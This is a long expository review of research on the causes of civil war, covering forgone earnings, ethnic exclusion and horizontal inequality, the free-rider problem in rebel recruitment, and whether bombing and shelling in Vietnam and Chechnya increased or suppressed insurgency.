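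Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer did more farm work, made more profit from it and spent fewer hours on illicit work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a war that had broken out nearby. Training without capital seemed to have little effect.

By accident, some men did not receive their farm inputs and expected a cash payment later instead. They cut back on illicit and mercenary activity the most. Their behaviour makes sense if they were weighing what they would lose by leaving, because a man who goes off to fight may miss the payment. If the programme had worked by making the men feel better treated, those still waiting for what they had been promised should have responded least.

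The experiment is the clearest evidence that what a man would give up affects his willingness to fight. But money may matter much more to people deciding whether to fight for pay in someone else's war than to people deciding whether to rebel against their own government, and people also join rebellions for reasons that have little to do with income. An experiment on individuals also cannot show whether a country with more jobs would have fewer wars, since a small rebel group may find enough recruits even if most young men turn it down.

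### A bad year and a poor country

The rainfall and price studies compare the same country in bad and better years, while the cross-country studies compare poor countries with rich ones. A drought changes wages for a season but leaves the roads, police and courts much as they were. A country that has been poor for a century differs from a rich one in all of these, and in the value of the prize that rebels could seize. So even if droughts had no effect on rebellion, poor countries could be more prone to war because their states are weak. And if droughts do start wars, that would not prove that decades of growth prevent them, because growth raises both wages and the value of the prize.

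Ciccone noted in 2011 that commodity prices, unlike rainfall, tend to stay at their new level for a long time. A lasting rise in the price of coffee raises pickers' wages, which gives them more to lose by rebelling, but it also makes coffee land more valuable to control. Studies of prices therefore measure the net effect, and a small result could mean that both effects are weak or that they nearly cancel out.

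Miguel and colleagues thought their results fitted two complementary explanations, that low earnings make rebels cheaper to recruit and that weak states are less able to stop them. They also accepted that a slump might increase inequality and cause resentment, but said the African data were too poor to test this. A family that loses its harvest may blame a government that sends no help, and the son who then joins the rebels has both lower earnings and a new grievance. Only the Liberian experiment does much to separate the effects of earnings and grievance, and its results favour the earnings explanation.

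None of these studies tests long-standing grievances very well. The rainfall and price estimates mostly control for everything about a country that stays the same, including a group's permanent exclusion from government as well as mountains and colonial history. Miguel and colleagues included ethnic diversity and democracy in some regressions and found no significant effect of either, but the estimate for ethnic diversity was only slightly larger than its standard error. A bad harvest may help explain why a war began in a particular year, while lasting discrimination helps explain why the country was at risk.

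## Excluded groups and inequality between groups

Ethnic diversity and income inequality, the usual proxies for grievance, predict civil war weakly or not at all in most of the early cross-country studies. Defenders of the grievance explanation reply that these proxies measure the wrong thing. In a 2013 book, Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug attributed the null results to measures that describe individuals, although rebels often fight in the name of a group.

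### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally income is spread among individuals or households, regardless of which group they belong to. Suppose a country has 50 northerners and 50 southerners. Half of the 100 people earn $1,000 a year and the other half earn $3,000, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If each region has 25 poor people and 25 rich ones, both regions average $2,000. If all the northerners are poor and all the southerners are rich, the average southerner earns three times as much as the average northerner, but the Gini coefficient is still 0.25 because the 100 incomes are the same.

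Inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups is called horizontal inequality, a term that the development economist Frances Stewart contrasted with "vertical" inequality among individuals. Horizontal inequality can be economic, social, political or cultural. If poverty is concentrated in a country's north, for example, poor northerners share a complaint and may also share a language, a religion and local leaders, which would make it easier to organise.

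Ethnic diversity has the same weakness as a proxy for grievance. If *n*ᵢ is the population share of group *i*, fractionalisation (the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups) is the sum over all groups of

*n*ᵢ(1 − *n*ᵢ)

Polarisation is high when a few large groups face each other. A simple version replaces *n*ᵢ with its square in the first position, so that large groups count for more:

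*n*ᵢ²(1 − *n*ᵢ)

Neither formula accounts for who governs. Two countries with identical populations can differ completely in political exclusion, meaning a group's lack of representation in the central executive.

| Country | Fractionalisation | Polarisation | Share of people in excluded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of 10%, all in government | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Two groups of 50%, both in government | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |
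| Two groups of 50%, one governing alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |

A country's ethnic make-up changes slowly, but a group can lose power suddenly. A study that relies only on ethnic fractionalisation therefore cannot detect the effect of a coup that removes one group's leaders from government.

### Rebellion among included and excluded groups

*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min 2010) measured exclusion directly with a new dataset, Ethnic Power Relations. Nearly 100 country experts helped judge how much executive power the leaders of each ethnic group held between 1946 and 2005. Executive power meant control of the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army, and the experts focused on whichever of these mattered most in each country.

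Gurr and his colleagues built an older dataset, Minorities at Risk, that mostly left out groups in power. Researchers who used it could compare disadvantaged groups with one another but not with the groups that governed, and their findings on discrimination were inconsistent. Gurr's own study of rebellions in the 1980s even linked political discrimination to less conflict.

The 2010 study's unit of analysis is the group-year, meaning one ethnic group in one calendar year. A conflict counts if fighting between the government and an organised opponent kills at least 25 people in a year, and it counts as ethnic if the armed organisation has ethnic aims and recruits mainly from one group. The study identifies 146 cases in which an armed organisation began such a conflict in a group's name. About half of the conflicts reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

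| Group's position | What it means | Group-years | Conflicts started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly or dominant | Governs alone or nearly alone | 3,381 | None possible | – |
| Senior partner | Holds the larger share of a joint government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner | Holds a smaller share | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy | Has power only in its region | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
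| Powerless | Has no power, but the state does not target it | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discriminated | The state deliberately keeps it from power | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues compare a rate of 0.66% for excluded groups with 0.23% for included ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the included groups contain some that govern alone, which by definition cannot rebel against themselves. Groups that shared power had a rate of 0.33%, half that of the excluded groups. Separatist groups inflate the rate for excluded groups, since every separatist group was involved in violence at some point. Without them, the rate is 0.57%.

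Groups with regional autonomy had the lowest rate of rebellion, although they had no power in the central government. Rebellion was therefore linked more to having no power anywhere than to lacking a seat in the cabinet. Even groups that the state discriminated against had a rate of only 0.93% a year, or about a 9% chance of rebellion over ten years.

Raw rates do not account for other differences between groups, so Cederman and colleagues used logit regressions to control for income, population, earlier conflicts and the time since the last one. They left out groups that governed alone. Excluded groups had about 3.4 times the odds of rebellion of power-sharing groups, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5.7. When the study counted only the 76 rebellions that reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the odds ratio was 4.

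Exclusion is more than a sign that a group lives in a badly governed country, where anyone can rebel. Cederman and colleagues estimated the effect of exclusion within countries, which removes lasting national features such as colonial history, and found an odds ratio of 3.8. Income no longer had a detectable effect. The test leaves out countries that had no ethnic conflict.

Cederman and colleagues' explanation begins with nationalism, the belief that people should be governed by their own kind. Where voters and officials hold this belief, politicians gain support by favouring their own group. A group outside government can then lose jobs, public services, protection from arbitrary violence and status. Cederman and colleagues do not claim that resentment is enough to cause rebellion. They expected larger groups to rebel more often because they have more potential fighters and money, and found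 that doubling a group's share of the population raised the odds of rebellion by about 22%. This effect could also reflect grievance, because excluding a third of the population is a more obvious injustice than excluding 1% of it.

The way the data were built may make excluded groups look more rebellious than they are. A group enters the dataset only if a political organisation claims to represent it in national politics or if the state discriminates against it. Small, peaceful groups that meet neither condition are therefore missing. Most of them presumably hold no power, so adding them would lower the rebellion rate among the excluded. Cederman and colleagues saw no danger of circularity because conflict occurred in only 0.45% of the years in which groups were mobilised or suffered discrimination. But this figure does not address the peaceful groups missing from the data.

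### Groups that have just lost power

Recent loss of power had a larger effect than exclusion itself. Groups whose position had worsened in the previous two years had about five times the odds of rebellion (95% range 2.4 to 11). Cederman and colleagues expected this because people who lose status tend to get angry and blame others, and leaders can use that anger to recruit supporters.

This is useful evidence because geography and long-standing poverty do not change in two years. However, a group that has just lost power may still have officers, weapons and contacts inside the state. In Togo, President Eyadéma had long filled the army with members of his own Kabré group. When he had to agree to share power in 1991, his followers in the army had both a new grievance and the means to act on it, and they launched a coup.

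The Togolese coup and the 1984 coup in Cameroon are the only two conflicts in which a group still in government fought within two years of losing influence, so the estimated effect of lost power among such groups depends on these two cases. Among excluded groups, the estimated effect is just as large and is based on more rebellions.

### Group wealth and the risk to countries

Studies of groups cannot show directly whether the new measures predict war better than the Gini coefficient, because the Gini coefficient describes a whole country. They also leave out countries where ethnicity plays no part in politics. Using the same data, Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) had already found that countries which excluded large parts of their population were more prone to conflict, while very diverse countries were not. They also found more infighting where many ethnic elites shared power.

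Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, then compared old and new measures for 1960 to 2005. They built one measure for political discrimination and one for the poverty of particular groups:

- The first takes the largest group that the state discriminates against and divides its size by the combined size of that group and those in power. If the group makes up 30% of the population and the rulers 10%, the result is 0.75.
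- The second divides the country's average income by the average income of its poorest ethnic group. A value of 2 means that the poorest group earns half the national average.

No global survey of group incomes existed, so Buhaug and colleagues laid a map of economic activity over a map of where ethnic groups live. They tested the resulting measures on 183 conflicts, which they divided by type.

| Measure | All conflicts | Ethnic conflicts over territory | Ethnic conflicts over the central government | Non-ethnic conflicts |
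|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest discriminated group | Higher risk | No clear effect | Higher risk | No clear effect |
| Income gap of the poorest group | Higher risk | Higher risk | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Gini coefficient | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher risk |
| Fractionalisation | Higher risk | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Different kinds of inequality are associated with different kinds of war. Large groups that suffer discrimination tend to fight for control of the central government, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. Countries with a very poor ethnic group have more separatist wars, such as those in Chechnya. This suggests that what a group can hope to win affects what it fights for, since a small group on the edge of a country has little chance of ruling it. Income inequality among individuals,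 measured by the Gini coefficient, predicts wars that are not about ethnicity.

The main results held when Buhaug and colleagues switched to Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars. Moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile of discrimination about doubled the risk of war, and the same change in the poorest group's income gap more than doubled it. Fractionalisation no longer had a general effect, so diverse countries seem to have more small conflicts but not more large wars.

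The evidence on wealth is weaker than the evidence on power. The estimated effect of the poorest group's income gap shrank when Buhaug and colleagues removed the most unequal observations, from Argentina, Russia and Thailand, although its link with separatist war became stronger. An index of overall inequality between groups, built like a Gini coefficient, did not predict any type of war. The income map describes only 1990, so Buhaug and colleagues had to assume that the relative wealth of regions changed little from 1960 to 2005. Some regions may also have been poor in 1990 because of earlier fighting, though they found little sign of this in other tests.

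The map also shows where production happens, which is not always where the income goes. An oil or gas field can make a region look rich while most of the money goes to the capital, which was the complaint in Aceh.

Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) found in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* that both relatively poor and relatively rich ethnic groups were more likely to fight after the Cold War. Buhaug and colleagues found no such effect of rich groups at the country level, and were unsure whether the difference came from the period and type of conflict or from combining group data by country. Rebellion by a rich group is hard to attribute to deprivation in the ordinary sense. The group may resent paying for poorer regions, but it also has more money to spend on a war.

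Buhaug and colleagues also tested whether the new measures helped to predict later wars. Using data up to 1999, they estimated one model with the group measures and another with fractionalisation and the Gini coefficient, then predicted which of 130 countries would have a new conflict between 2000 and 2009. With a predicted risk of at least 50% counted as a warning, the group model correctly identified 8 of the 26 countries that had new conflicts and gave nine false alarms. The model with the older measures identified 4 and gave ten false alarms. The paper reports the group model's success rate as 44%, but 8 of 26 is 31%.

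That comparison depends on the 50% threshold. On a measure that covers all thresholds, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the group model scored 0.76 and the other model 0.73. The group measures therefore improve prediction only modestly. One of the 26 conflicts is also questionable, because the data count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a civil war in the United States.

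Including more groups in government does not always prevent conflict. Countries with ethnic power-sharing made up less than a third of the observations but more than 60% of those in which an ethnic conflict over the central government began. Sharing power may create rivals who are close enough to the presidency to seize it. Governments may also share power mainly where groups are already hostile, in response to the risk of conflict.

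### Polarisation and what groups fight over

Polarisation offers another explanation for the weak results on diversity. In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011) argued that the right measure depends on what the groups are fighting over. If the prize is private, such as oil revenue or government jobs, the winners divide it among themselves and the losers do not care who won. If it is public, such as control of policy or religion, the winner's choice affects everyone, so losing to a group with very different preferences is worse than losing to a similar one.

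Their polarisation measure therefore includes the distance between groups as well as their sizes. In their model, *P* is polarisation, *F* is fractionalisation, and λ is the share of the prize that is public. If people care about the rest of their group as much as about themselves, the intensity of conflict is approximately

λ*P* + (1 − λ)*F*

When the whole prize is public (λ = 1), only polarisation matters, and when it is all private (λ = 0), only fractionalisation does.

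In data for 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, polarisation and fractionalisation both predicted conflict, polarisation more strongly. Esteban and colleagues used oil reserves to indicate a private prize and measures of autocracy to indicate a public one, since an autocrat can impose more on the losers. As the model predicted, polarisation mattered more where the prize was more public, and fractionalisation mattered more where it was more private.

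The model assumes that groups are already in conflict and explains how intense the conflict becomes. The main tests therefore measure whether a conflict was under way, not whether one started. Polarisation also doesn't capture who holds power, so it cannot replace a measure of exclusion. When Buhaug and colleagues replaced fractionalisation with a polarisation index, their results for discrimination and the poorest group's income gap changed little.

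### Do governments exclude the groups they fear?

Governments may consider the risk of rebellion when they choose whom to include. A government that expects a group to rebel might remove that group's leaders from the cabinet and the army. Exclusion would then be partly an effect of the expected rebellion, which is a form of reverse causation.

The bias can exaggerate or understate the effect of exclusion. Suppose that exclusion doubles every group's yearly risk of rebellion, from 1% to 2% for strong groups and from 0.2% to 0.4% for weak ones. If governments exclude strong groups and include weak ones, the risk will be 2% among excluded groups and 0.2% among included ones, so exclusion will appear to raise the risk tenfold. If governments include strong groups to placate them and exclude weak ones, the risk will be 0.4% among excluded groups and 1% among included ones, so exclusion will appear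 to lower it.

In *Who Inherits the State?*, Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016) used colonial history to identify differences in groups' power at independence that were unrelated to the threat the groups posed. British officials often governed through traditional rulers, who kept or strengthened their local power, while French officials pushed traditional rulers aside and concentrated decisions in the colonial capital. A group living far from the coast therefore had a better chance of entering the first independent government if the British had ruled it rather than the French.

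Wucherpfennig and colleagues used this difference as an instrument, as Miguel and colleagues had used rainfall, and related conflict only to the part of inclusion that the difference predicts. Among 167 African and Asian groups, inclusion reduced conflict by more than a simple comparison suggests. This would be expected if governments tended to placate dangerous groups by including them, and it is evidence against the idea that exclusion is linked to rebellion only because governments exclude groups they fear will rebel.

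The method assumes that the different effect of distance in the two empires influenced later conflict only through inclusion. *Colonial Style and Post-Colonial Ethnic Conflict in Africa* gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that British rule left ethnic groups competing as equals, which made conflict more frequent and intense, while French rule left a centralised bureaucracy that held conflict back. A general difference between the empires would not bias the estimate, because the instrument relies on how much distance mattered in each. But if British rule left remote groups better organised as well as better represented, the effects of organisation and representation on conflict would be hard to separate. Jeong's research on the British Empire found that high levels of indirect rule (rule through local leaders) had limited or mixed effects on later ethnic warfare.

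The political scientist McAlexander has also directly challenged the supposed difference between the two empires. According to Wucherpfennig and Cederman's *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* (2022), he measured indirect rule in British colonies by the share of court cases that customary courts heard. He found the opposite of the expected pattern and suggested that the differences in inclusion came from policies during decolonisation.

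Wucherpfennig and Cederman replied that one cannot tell from a colony's average which of its groups the British ruled indirectly. They also showed that, across 15 former colonies, indirect rule was more common where more people lived far from the coast (a correlation of 0.66). If distance from the coast led to indirect rule, an analysis that treats the two as separate influences gives a misleading estimate of the effect of distance.

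They then tried a different instrument on 111 African groups. They expected groups that had their own states before colonisation to do better under the British, who could govern through existing rulers. In British colonies, these groups were more likely than others to enter the first independent government, while in French colonies there was no clear difference. A simple comparison showed almost no link between inclusion and conflict (coefficient −0.16, standard error 0.33), but with the instrument, inclusion strongly reduced conflict (−1.36, standard error 0.53).

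Wucherpfennig and Cederman called this result preliminary, with good reason. In the joint model that produces the −1.36, the estimated advantage of former states under British rule is 1.03 with a standard error of 0.69, which chance could easily explain. An instrument this weak can give very misleading estimates. The earlier test is better evidence because it used more groups, but both tests cover only former British and French colonies.

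Including one group can also mean excluding another. Lange argues in *Legacies of British Rule* that where the British had colonised large, long-standing states, the new rulers commonly tried to build the nation around the dominant community and excluded smaller ones. He links this to wars for national self-rule. Former states may therefore have made rebellion less likely among the groups that inherited them but more likely among their neighbours. Wucherpfennig and Cederman tested whether stateless groups living alongside a group with a state fared differently under the two empires, and found no evidence that they did.

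### Exclusion or distance?

Another objection is that excluded groups often live far from the capital, in places the government can hardly police. They might rebel because the government cannot easily stop them, rather than because they are excluded. The 2010 study does not control for distance or terrain, because Cederman and colleagues did not yet have maps of the groups in their dataset. Comparing groups within one country does not solve this problem, since some live much farther from the capital than others.

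Cederman and colleagues mapped ethnic groups in their 2009 study, but they paired governments only with excluded groups. They could therefore show which excluded groups fight, but not whether included groups in equally remote places would fight less. Tollefsen and Buhaug came closer to answering this in their study of Africa, because they tested exclusion and inaccessibility together, and both effects largely held.

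Two other patterns in the 2010 data suggest that distance from the capital is not the whole explanation. Groups with regional autonomy presumably tend to live outside the capital region, yet they rebelled less often than groups that shared power. The strong effect of recently losing power is also hard to attribute to distance, because losing power does not change where a group lives.

Distance and exclusion may be parts of one process, as Carter and colleagues argued for rugged terrain. If remote groups are excluded and then rebel because of it, controlling for exclusion makes remoteness look less important than it is. A government may also exclude a remote group because it cannot govern the area, in which case the same weakness produces both the grievance and the opportunity to rebel. Existing studies show that exclusion adds to the risk from remoteness, but they do not show how much of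 the risk would disappear if remote groups joined the government.

### Inequality that people do not resent

The measures in these studies describe a group's position but not what its members think of it. Buhaug and colleagues accepted that unequal wealth does not produce grievance by itself. Members of the poorer group have to compare themselves with others, decide that the difference is unjust and blame the government for it. A poor group may blame its poverty on bad soil or distance from the sea, while a prosperous group may be convinced that the central government is unfairly taking its wealth.

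If measured inequality and felt injustice differ only by chance, the studies probably understate the effect of grievance, because random measurement error tends to weaken a measure's link with the outcome. But the difference may not be random. If rebel leaders produce grievance, as in Collier and Hoeffler's 2000 model, they can do so best where they already have money and an organisation. Measured inequality would then predict rebellion mainly where someone had the means to turn it into a grievance. Testing this requires asking people, before the fighting starts, whether they feel wronged. Neither the Ethnic Power Relations expert ratings nor the income maps contain this information.

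## Who joins a rebellion, and what state violence does to recruitment

Most members of an excluded group never take up arms, and a rebel army may number only a few thousand. Comparisons of countries and groups cannot explain why one villager joins while his neighbour, who has the same income, language and complaints, stays at home.

### Risking one's life for a shared victory

Collier and Hoeffler expect few rebellions against injustice because of the free-rider problem. People who stay at home share in the victory, so each person is better off letting others fight. Suppose a rebel victory would be worth $10,000 to a peasant, and his joining a force of 2,000 raises its chance of winning by one in 2,000. Whether the cause is just or greedy, his fighting then brings him an expected gain of $5 and a serious risk of death.

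Let *B* be what victory is worth to one person and *d* the amount by which his joining raises the chance of victory. Let *s* be whatever he gets only by taking part, *J* the harm he expects if he joins, and *H* the harm he expects if he stays at home. He joins if

*dB* + *s* > *J* − *H*

One recruit barely changes a rebellion's chance of winning, so the benefits of victory give a self-interested person little reason to join. That person will join only if the private rewards are large or staying at home is nearly as dangerous as joining.

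There are three common explanations for why people join. Rebel leaders can offer private rewards such as pay, food and loot, which raise *s*. They can threaten or abduct people who refuse, which raises *H*. Or people may value taking part whatever the result, because of a moral or emotional commitment. This also raises *s*, but no commander has to pay for it.

The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein tested these answers in Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. For *Who Fights?* (2008) they surveyed more than 1,000 former fighters and far fewer people who had not fought. They found some support for each answer and concluded that the rivalry between them was artificial. Coercion mattered a great deal, since most of the rebel fighters surveyed said the rebels had abducted them.

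Humphreys and Weinstein found that poverty, lack of schooling and political alienation predicted joining the rebels, but also joining the militias that fought them. This is their most awkward result for the grievance explanation. If these conditions had led people to rebel because they blamed the government, they should not have led others to fight on its side. Humphreys and Weinstein suggested that such people may be easier for any armed group to recruit or manipulate. Militiamen could have had their own grievances against rebels who attacked their villages, but the survey still shows that a poor and alienated recruit is not necessarily protesting against the state.

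Elisabeth Wood's 2003 book on the civil war in El Salvador makes the strongest case for moral commitment as a motive for supporting rebels. Peasants gained land as the landlords fled, but even those who had not helped the rebels could farm it, so access to land does not explain who did. The supporters she interviewed spoke of outrage at the security forces' violence and of pride in acting against it, which she called "pleasure in agency". On this account, the government's violence helped the rebels overcome their free-rider problem.

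The argument so far assumes that staying at home is fairly safe, which Kalyvas and Kocher dispute in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*. They accept that rebels may hope for shared benefits later, but argue that the harms of a civil war are also shared, since they fall on people who take no part. Their opening example is Primo Levi's account of the Italian partisan band he tried to form during the Second World War. It had no arms, money or contacts, and it filled up with outcasts who wanted protection, a hiding place, a fire or a pair of shoes. In terms of the inequality above, *H* had risen close to *J*, so a very small *s* was enough for them to join. When soldiers kill villagers without checking who is a rebel, joining a band that has weapons and lookouts can be safer than staying at home.

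State violence leads people to join rebellions out of both fear and anger, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A young man who joins after a raid on his village may want revenge, or a rifle and somewhere to hide.

### Asking recruits and bystanders

For the 2023 edition of *Journey to Extremism in Africa*, the United Nations Development Programme interviewed nearly 2,200 people in eight African countries, more than 1,000 of them former members of violent extremist groups. Nearly half of those who had joined voluntarily named a specific event that led them to do so. Of these, 71% named a human rights abuse, often by state security forces. That is about a third of all volunteers, though the 71% is often repeated as if it applied to all recruits. A quarter of the volunteers gave the hope of a job as their main reason for joining.

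Retrospective accounts can be unreliable. Former fighters may have forgotten how they felt, or may have learned the group's justifications after joining. Those in custody may also think that a brother's death sounds like a better reason for joining than a wage.

Interviews with rebel recruits cannot show how often abuse produces rebels, even if the recruits are perfectly honest. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, objected that studies based on the testimony of victims who became rebels leave out the victims who considered joining and decided against it. Interviews might show, for example, that 70% of recruits in a region had lost a relative to the army, but not how common this was in the whole population. Losing a relative would be a very strong predictor of joining if 5% of the population had suffered such a loss, but would predict nothing if 70% had.

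Between 1964 and 1968 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, interviewed 2,400 defectors and prisoners from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. According to Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, a RAND study found that volunteers were significantly more likely than men drafted by force to report grievances against the government, such as a false accusation or the killing or rape of a relative. They were also more likely to report economic hardship. Because draftees were less likely to report such grievances, the volunteers' accounts are harder to dismiss as stories that every prisoner told. But the hardship the volunteers reported also supports the forgone-earnings argument.

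Surveys of the general population include people who did not join a rebellion as well as those who did. In *Explaining Support for Political Violence*, Dyrstad and Hillesund (2020) used 2016 surveys from Guatemala, Nepal and Northern Ireland to measure perceived grievance and political efficacy, the belief that one's own political activity can make a difference. Support for violence rose with grievance and fell with efficacy. There was some evidence that the two interact, with grievance linked to less support for violence among people with high political efficacy. Peace Science Digest's summary of the research, *Why Do Individuals Support Political Violence?*, reports this pattern for Northern Ireland and Nepal.

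Dyrstad and Hillesund use efficacy to measure perceived political opportunity. This is the chance of getting redress peacefully, unlike the opportunity for rebellion that mountains or diamonds provide, and people who perceive more of it tend to support violence less. The result suggests that a government can reduce support for violence among aggrieved people by giving them a way to be heard, even before it removes the grievance. But the survey took place only once, in countries with past conflicts, and people who already approve of violence may exaggerate their grievances and describe politics as useless to justify it.

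Lemieux, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Support for political mobilization and protest in Egypt and Morocco*, avoided that problem by assigning the grievance themselves. In 2013 they asked 517 Egyptians and 462 Moroccans to imagine belonging to an oppressed ethnic minority in a fictional country. Each person read one of eight randomly assigned versions of the story and then said what they would do. The versions varied how badly the majority treated the group, how likely activists were to be punished, and how good the chances were of acting successfully.

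The level of grievance made no difference to respondents' decisions, although an earlier American study by some of the same researchers had found that it did. Willingness to use violence depended mainly on personality, especially a liking for hierarchy between groups. This is limited evidence against grievance, because even the mild version described an oppressed minority, and reading about a fictional wrong is a poor substitute for suffering a real one. About half of the respondents in each country were willing to protest, but very few chose violence. In the Egyptian sample, about eight people (1.6%) chose the most popular bombing target, a student union. Lemieux and colleagues acknowledged that such small numbers limit what can be inferred.

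All these surveys measure what people say about violence. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, distinguishes support as an attitude from support as action, and the two can differ because of the free-rider problem. A person may approve of the rebels and do nothing for them, or feed them because he is afraid. To learn whether state violence produces rebels, researchers need to observe what people do after it in places where its victims were determined by chance.

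### Bombing in South Vietnam

Armies usually bomb places where they already expect resistance. If bombed villages later have more rebels, the resistance may have caused the bombing, which is another case of reverse causation. Dell and Querubin used records of the American war in Vietnam to avoid this problem.

From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each one to the nearest whole number, and combined the rounded scores into a single security grade from A to E. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, which could be enough to change the overall grade. Military planners saw only the grade, which was one of the factors they used to allocate bombing missions each week.

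Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores, which had never been printed, from the surviving answers and the computer's formulas. They then compared hamlets just below a cut-off with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been alike beforehand, but planners bombed the ones just below significantly more often. Dell and Querubin used this accident of rounding as an instrument, much as Miguel and colleagues used rainfall. They checked their approach against a trial period in 1969, when the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them. Being just below a cut-off had no effect then, so the grade seems to have mattered only through how planners used it. They also found no evidence that the military used the grades systematically to send ground or naval forces.

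Dell and Querubin found that bombing strengthened the insurgents. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; 38% of villages in the sample had one. It also raised the chance of active Viet Cong political organisation by 25 points, and of attacks on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. The squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase was not just insurgents moving in from elsewhere. Bombing had little effect on neighbouring villages, and any effect tended to be in the same direction.

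The estimates apply only to bombs that fell because of a grade. They don't cover strikes on important targets that planners had detailed intelligence about and would have bombed whatever the grade was. The bombing was also imprecise. Half of the bombs dropped by one common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to miss a guerrilla base and hit a village.

It is harder to say why the bombing backfired. Dell and Querubin stress grievance, and quote a soldier who went south to fight after an American bomb killed his fiancée. But they also note that economic destruction leaves people with less to lose by joining. Bombing lowered the probability that the local government collected taxes by 25 percentage points and reduced access to primary school by 16. It therefore weakened the state as well as angering the population, and guerrillas can operate more easily in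 villages where officials have stopped working. The study provides strong evidence that harsh treatment increased rebellion, but much less evidence that resentment was the reason.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions, one where the US Army relied on heavy firepower and one where the Marines placed small units in villages and built schools, roads and hospitals. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there had better opinions of both the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two forces may have differed in other ways, though the hamlets were similar before the war reached them.

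### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall found the opposite effect in Russia's second war in Chechnya. He studied 159 artillery strikes on towns and villages between 2000 and 2005, fired from two Russian bases. One base, responsible for 71% of the shelling, practised "harassment and interdiction", firing at random intervals and for varying lengths of time without evidence of enemy movement. He attributed most of the remaining shelling to accidents and drunken soldiers, citing prosecutions and testimony from officers and villagers.

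Of the 147 populated places within range, 73 were hit at least once. Lyall matched each strike with a similar place that had not been shelled, using population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison, the number of recent insurgent attacks and other characteristics. He then counted attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
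|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the villages that were not shelled, a difference equal to 24% of the shelled villages' earlier level. Strikes that killed or wounded people were followed by fewer attacks than strikes that did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attacks were simply revenge. Lyall estimated that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, which would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The strikes killed at least 265 people.

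A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the shelling was really random, given how armies normally use this kind of fire. A gunner who fires at random times may still choose the area he fires at. Lyall argues that none of the characteristics he measured predicted which villages were hit much better than a coin toss, and he matched villages on earlier attacks to account for what the Russians might have known about them. The Russians may still have had information that he lacked, but if they had been aiming at villages where they expected trouble, attacks should have risen after the strikes rather than fallen.

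A more serious limitation is that Lyall measured rebel attacks, which can fall while recruitment rises if rebels hold back to spare a village or spend three months training new men. Lyall argued against this partly on the grounds that Chechen custom demands quick revenge. He also tested whether rebels had moved elsewhere, and thought it unlikely because they were mostly organised village by village. The comparison also misses anger that spreads across the whole region. Villagers who had not been shelled lived within range of the same guns, so the study measures the effect of one more strike where everybody already expected shelling.

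### When repression deters and when it recruits

The different lengths of time the two studies cover do not explain their conflicting results. In Vietnam, security worsened quickly enough to lower a hamlet's grade in the next quarter, a period about as long as Lyall's 90 days, and the lower grade then brought more bombs. Both studies also counted insurgent attacks, which rose in Vietnam and fell in Chechnya.

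The joining inequality helps to explain how both can be right. State violence adds to *s* by giving people a reason for revenge. It also changes *J* and *H*, and its effect on the appeal of joining depends on which rises more. If soldiers punish only people who work with the rebels, *J* rises and staying out remains safe, so repression should deter joining. If bombs fall on villages regardless of what anyone does, *H* rises, and rebels who can offer protection will find recruits. But the Chechen shelling was as indiscriminate as the bombing, so the distinction between selective and indiscriminate violence cannot explain the difference by itself.

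Lyall argues that indiscriminate violence suppresses a rebellion when it shows that the rebels cannot protect anyone. At a very large scale, it can drive away the people who feed and fund them. At a smaller scale, villagers may blame the rebels for attracting fire and respond by pressing them to stop, siding with the government, or forming their own militias. He expects rebels to give way most easily when they are weak, depend on local people, and have no outside support.

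American strategists had also counted on villagers turning against the guerrillas to avoid being attacked. Leaflets dropped on South Vietnam warned villagers that supporting the Viet Cong would get their homes destroyed and told them to make the guerrillas leave. Dell and Querubin ask how unarmed civilians could have done so. The Viet Cong also had the support of a neighbouring communist state, while the Chechen rebels in 2000 were 70 or 80 bands of 10 to 25 men, facing nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers in a territory the size of New Jersey. Vietnamese villagers who turned against the guerrillas could not expect the Americans to stay and protect them, because US forces were withdrawing during the years Dell and Querubin studied.

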